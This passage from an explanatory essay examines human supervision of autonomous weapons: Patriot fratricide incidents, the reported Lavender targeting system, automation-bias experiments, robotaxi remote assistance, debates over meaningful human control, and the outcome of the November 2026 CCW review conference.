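The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004) found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew knew little of what other units could see. Their training taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

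About a day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who helped draft Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, writes that the system was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew were ordered to make their launchers ready, and when they did, the system, which was in automatic mode, fired without an order to fire. They still had the power to intervene, but did not realise that making the launchers ready would be enough to start an attack.

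The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It concluded that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face. The Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the invasion, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody. The board recommended giving operators more control.

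The Vincennes crew misread or misheard an altitude that the computer had right, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait believed a computer that was wrong. Neither "trust the system" nor "trust your own judgement" would have been a safe rule in both cases. Operators need some way to tell whether the system or their own judgement is wrong, and the Patriot crew, with only a minute and poor communications, had little chance of doing so.

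The Patriot also shows that supervision can fail even when nobody has to interpret human behaviour. An aircraft's speed, height and identification signal are much simpler to interpret than a frightened man's movements.

### Lavender

People can have more than a minute to review a machine's output and still check very little. In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham described software of the same name that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

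Lavender produced names, and people decided on the attacks. But one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women in such roles, so a woman on the list was a mistake. This check could not detect male civilians who had been listed by mistake. The officers said an earlier manual check of several hundred names had found the software right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

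The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, it said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts must independently check that each target meets the conditions of international law and Israeli rules.

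The two accounts agree that software organised the intelligence and that people had to review it, but disagree about how thorough that review was. The similar stories of six officers are substantial evidence, though the officers are anonymous and may not have seen how other units worked. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would settle much of the disagreement, but the military has not published them.

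A thorough review of 37,000 names would have been difficult. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could get through the list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At two hours each, which is still a short time to establish someone's role in an armed group, it would take about 37 years. When software produces names faster than people can investigate them, it puts pressure on analysts to rush, even if the rules require a careful investigation.

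### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment on both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, with different descriptions of how well that source had been tested.

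People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people with the most knowledge. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and how the system was described also made a difference.

This pattern is a problem for armies, because a short course on AI could move an operator from mild distrust to excessive trust. But the experiment compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, rather than training them, and they may have differed in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public at a screen, with nobody's life at stake.

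*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to a decision about killing. Volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to decide from memory whether to fire a simulated missile at each one. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most volunteers changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than chance. Relying on memory probably made them easier to sway than people watching live video, but a supervisor glancing between 20 screens may be in a similar position.

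A broader review suggests that human supervision can help when people are better than the machine at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than people alone. If soldiers are better than machines at recognising an improvised surrender, putting a soldier in charge of that judgement should help. It would help less with identifying aircraft on a radar screen, where the machine may be better and the person may wrongly overrule it.

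One simple precaution is to ask the supervisor for a judgement before showing the machine's. This would not remove the bias, since Holbrook's volunteers had already given their judgements and still changed them. But it would leave a record of disagreements, and an army could require the weapon to hold fire whenever the two judgements differed.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies supervise many machines with few people, and this mostly works. A remote assistant usually answers the car's questions instead of steering it. The car stops or slows down, sends a question with its camera images, and continues driving itself once it has an answer.

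In November 2023 Cruise told CNBC that its cars received help from remote assistants 2 to 4 per cent of the time, and that one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars. If each of 20 cars independently needs help 3 per cent of the time, two or more will need it at once about 12 per cent of the time. A car waiting at the kerb may then be delayed by a minute, but if two drones under one supervisor dive at the same time, one attack could go ahead unsupervised.

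Many vehicles can need human help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a junction with no working lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and waiting cars added to the congestion. Staffing based on an average day was not enough to handle the surge.

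A battle would produce such peaks regularly. If a company of soldiers decided to surrender, every drone overhead might send a request for human help within the same few seconds.

A human assistant can make mistakes, as when one told a Waymo car in Austin that the school bus ahead had no active signals. A second assistant might have prevented the error, as might a rule that kept the car stopped while a stop arm was visible, whatever the assistant said. Weapons designers could use a similar rule, so that a supervisor could order the machine to hold fire but could not order it to ignore raised hands.

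### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to exclude nominal control, such as a person pressing a button every time it lights up. Horowitz and Scharre proposed three requirements in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, for effective control.

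Under these requirements, what a person knows can matter more than whether they can approve or stop an attack. Spending 20 seconds on a name and its score would probably not count as meaningful control, even though a person approved each attack. Firing a torpedo that nobody can recall might count, if the crew had identified the ship and knew how the torpedo would behave.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings, a condition they call tracking. A second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

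Tracking is close to the definition of understanding used for the car at the kerb. A weapon that does not respond to surrender fails the tracking condition if its commander would want to spare people who surrender. So on this account, supervision cannot entirely replace the machine's own ability to respond to people unless the supervisor is there at the time to respond for it.

The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but delegates were still arguing in 2025 about what it meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

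### Or meaningful human command?

In *Meaningful Human Command*, military researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the term "meaningful human control" because, they argue, it assumes machines with little autonomy and a supervisor who micromanages them. They propose modelling the relationship between human and machine on mission command, the approach that many Western armies use with their own soldiers.

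Under mission command, a commander sets out the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and how much risk is acceptable. Subordinates then decide how to achieve that result within those constraints. The practice goes back to the Prussian army, and it suits battles in which headquarters can't see what is happening or get a message through. Hepworth and colleagues see the same need with robots, because one soldier may have to direct several of them over an unreliable connection. The commander keeps responsibility, authority and accountability throughout.

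The proposal is realistic about communications and about the number of machines per person. But mission command works because the subordinate understands things that the order leaves out. A lieutenant ordered to take a hill knows without being told that a man waving a bedsheet there is no longer a target. The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use bases mutual trust on competence in the task at hand, and requires shared understanding before subordinates can use their initiative. A machine that cannot recognise surrender lacks both the competence and the understanding for that part of the task.

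Hepworth and colleagues accept that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. Mission command could work well for a robot that has to find a route or carry ammunition, where initiative rarely requires it to interpret people. In attacks on people, however, mission command leaves the machine to interpret human behaviour, and its ability to do that is in doubt. A commander can state an intention to spare anyone who surrenders, but the machine still has to recognise when someone is surrendering.

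### How long a leash?

If no supervisor can respond during the attack, the person who launches the weapon has to know enough beforehand. That person can look at the target first if the weapon is on what Sparrow calls a tight leash, but a weapon on a long leash may strike somebody who was nowhere near the area at launch.

A rough model shows how the danger grows with time. Suppose that people whom the law protects enter the area at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and that the weapon would attack a fraction q of them because they fit its target profile. The probability that it meets at least one such person within t hours is:

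P = 1 − exp(−λ × q × t)

If one civilian enters a quiet area every ten hours on average, λ is 0.1. The table compares a profile that fits anyone with a human shape (q = 1) to a narrower one, such as for a type of military radar, that would fit only one civilian in 1,000.

| Time between launch and impact | Profile fits any person | Profile fits 1 civilian in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2% | less than 0.001% |
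| 40 minutes | 6% | 0.007% |
| 6 hours | 45% | 0.06% |
| 24 hours | 91% | 0.2% |

The figures are invented, but they show how limits on targets, places and duration can substitute for one another. Doubling the area would roughly double λ, which would have the same effect as doubling the time. A narrow enough target profile allows a much longer search, which is why an anti-submarine weapon can operate for a long time in the open sea without much danger to civilians. A weapon that attacks anything with a human shape would need a very short time limit, even in an almost empty place.

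The model leaves out people the weapon harms without aiming at them, such as a family living beside the radar. It also treats arrivals as random. If shelling drives a whole village onto the road, λ can rise a hundredfold within minutes, and whoever launched the weapon may be unable to call it back.

Surrender is harder to deal with because it can happen without anyone entering the area. Soldiers the commander lawfully targeted at launch may give up before the weapon reaches them, or even because it is coming. The Iraqis on Faylaka Island waved bedsheets when they heard the drone, and the Russians in the wrecked dugout announced their surrender as a robot approached. A commander who had studied either group closely a minute earlier would have seen soldiers who were still fighting.

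The person who launches a weapon can be confident that the people it strikes will be legitimate targets only under fairly narrow conditions. The area must be under observation until launch, or so remote that civilians are very unlikely to enter it. The time between launch and impact must be short compared with how long people would take to arrive. Surrender before impact must also be very unlikely, or someone must be able to stop the attack if a target surrenders. A missile aimed at a firing artillery piece 20 seconds away probably meets these conditions, but a drone that hunts soldiers across a stretch of front for an hour does not, even if there are no civilians within ten kilometres.

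Sparrow would not blame the crew that fired the torpedo if the enemy surrendered too late for them to stop it. An army has less of an excuse if it chose an hour-long search when it could have used a shorter one or kept a connection to the weapon open.

### What self-driving cars can teach about limits

Self-driving cars also operate within limits. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, which can include roads, speeds, weather and times of day. In June 2022, California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, but not in heavy rain or fog. The company could then extend these conditions as it gathered evidence.

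An army could similarly approve a weapon in stages, first for the open sea and then for a defended perimeter, with separate tests for each. The weapon's software could enforce some of the limits by switching the weapon off when it leaves the approved area or reaches its time limit.

The comparison has a weakness, however, because a car's approved conditions mostly describe its surroundings, and it still meets all kinds of people within them. Elaine Herzberg crossed a road that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times, but the software could not handle her behaviour. Similarly, knowing that a weapon is in the right place on a clear day does not establish what the people there are doing.

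Nobody can keep a battlefield within the conditions a weapon is approved for, either. California can order a driverless-car company off the road in bad weather, and pedestrians rarely try to push a car outside its design limits. But an enemy who learns that a weapon works only in daylight will move at night, and the weapon's owners will then be tempted to use it at night too.

### Should weapons that target people be banned?

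Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. It repeated the call in an August 2026 working paper (ICRC, 2026) and proposed restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars. It also wants limits on where, for how long and how extensively armies use these weapons, and wants people to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

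The ICRC's case is partly legal. Whether someone may be attacked depends on facts that sensors often can't detect and that can change between launch and impact. A military radar rarely stops being a target in this way. The ICRC also argues on ethical grounds that letting a machine process determine who dies takes away human agency and disregards the dignity of the person killed. Better software could weaken the legal argument but not the ethical one. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, called for the same ban.

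A commander can apply the line between people and objects before launch, without predicting how well the software will interpret anyone. But a tank's crew may climb out and raise their hands, and the ban would not require a weapon that targets the tank to notice them. The ban would also cover a sentry gun in a fenced-off zone where nobody is supposed to be. People do enter such places to give themselves up, which weakens what looks like the easiest case for an exception. North Korean soldiers, for example, have defected across the heavily guarded border with the South.

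Opponents of new prohibitions say that the law of war already covers these weapons. It forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks on people who surrender, whatever the weapon. In "Out of the Loop" (2013), the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, that the law can regulate how armies use them, and that a ban would be premature. Wood's example of the command centre in a city adds a humanitarian reason to oppose a ban, since banning the small drone might leave the attacker free to use the deadlier bomb.

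The United States made a related case in a working paper before the review conference in November 2026. According to the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), it argued that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians when armies use it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding text, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Russia also argues that existing law is sufficient, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), while most participating governments replied that the law of war was not written for automated targeting decisions.

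Existing law forbids the worst outcomes, but it is much less helpful to a commander who has to decide whether a drone may search for 20 minutes or two hours, and two armies could answer differently in good faith. More specific rules would reduce that disagreement, and a ban on targeting people would remove it for the most dangerous category. A drawback is that the ban would also cover any future weapon that recognised surrender better than soldiers do, but no public test has shown that such a weapon exists, and states could amend the treaty if one did. Wood's example is a better objection to a total ban than the general claim that the law is adequate, but it concerns an attack on a building already identified as a military objective. Treaty drafters could write an exception for such attacks without permitting weapons that search a street for people.

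### What states decided in November 2026

The main forum for these arguments is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a future text. The elements describe these weapons as able to identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening, and exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and timing. That would leave out most weapons under close human control, and presumably Lavender too, since people chose the targets.

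The elements cover much of what supervision and limits can do. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, they call for these weapons to operate under responsible human command and control, with suitable limits on target type, duration, area and scale. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable them. States should also take measures against automation bias and bias in data and AI models, and responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger version. The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles, without agreeing to ban unpredictable weapons or those that target people.

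The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. The proposals differed widely.

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
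| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under the adopted final document, the expert group will draw up by consensus an instrument that sets out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should put it into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference endorsed the September elements but added no prohibition of its own.

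The choice of verb was deliberate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a draft shown at about two in the morning of 21 November would have had states "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the adopted wording is consistent with this account.

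Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The step is small. The group previously had only to draw up elements of an instrument, and it must now write the instrument itself. According to JURIST, the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

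Those three countries are a small minority. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had called on the convention's members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The other two votes against came from Belarus and North Korea, and China abstained. The Assembly can act by majority, and supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one among themselves, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the earlier two.

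The expert group next meets on 1 March 2027. Meanwhile, each army decides for itself how long its weapons may search, and for whom.
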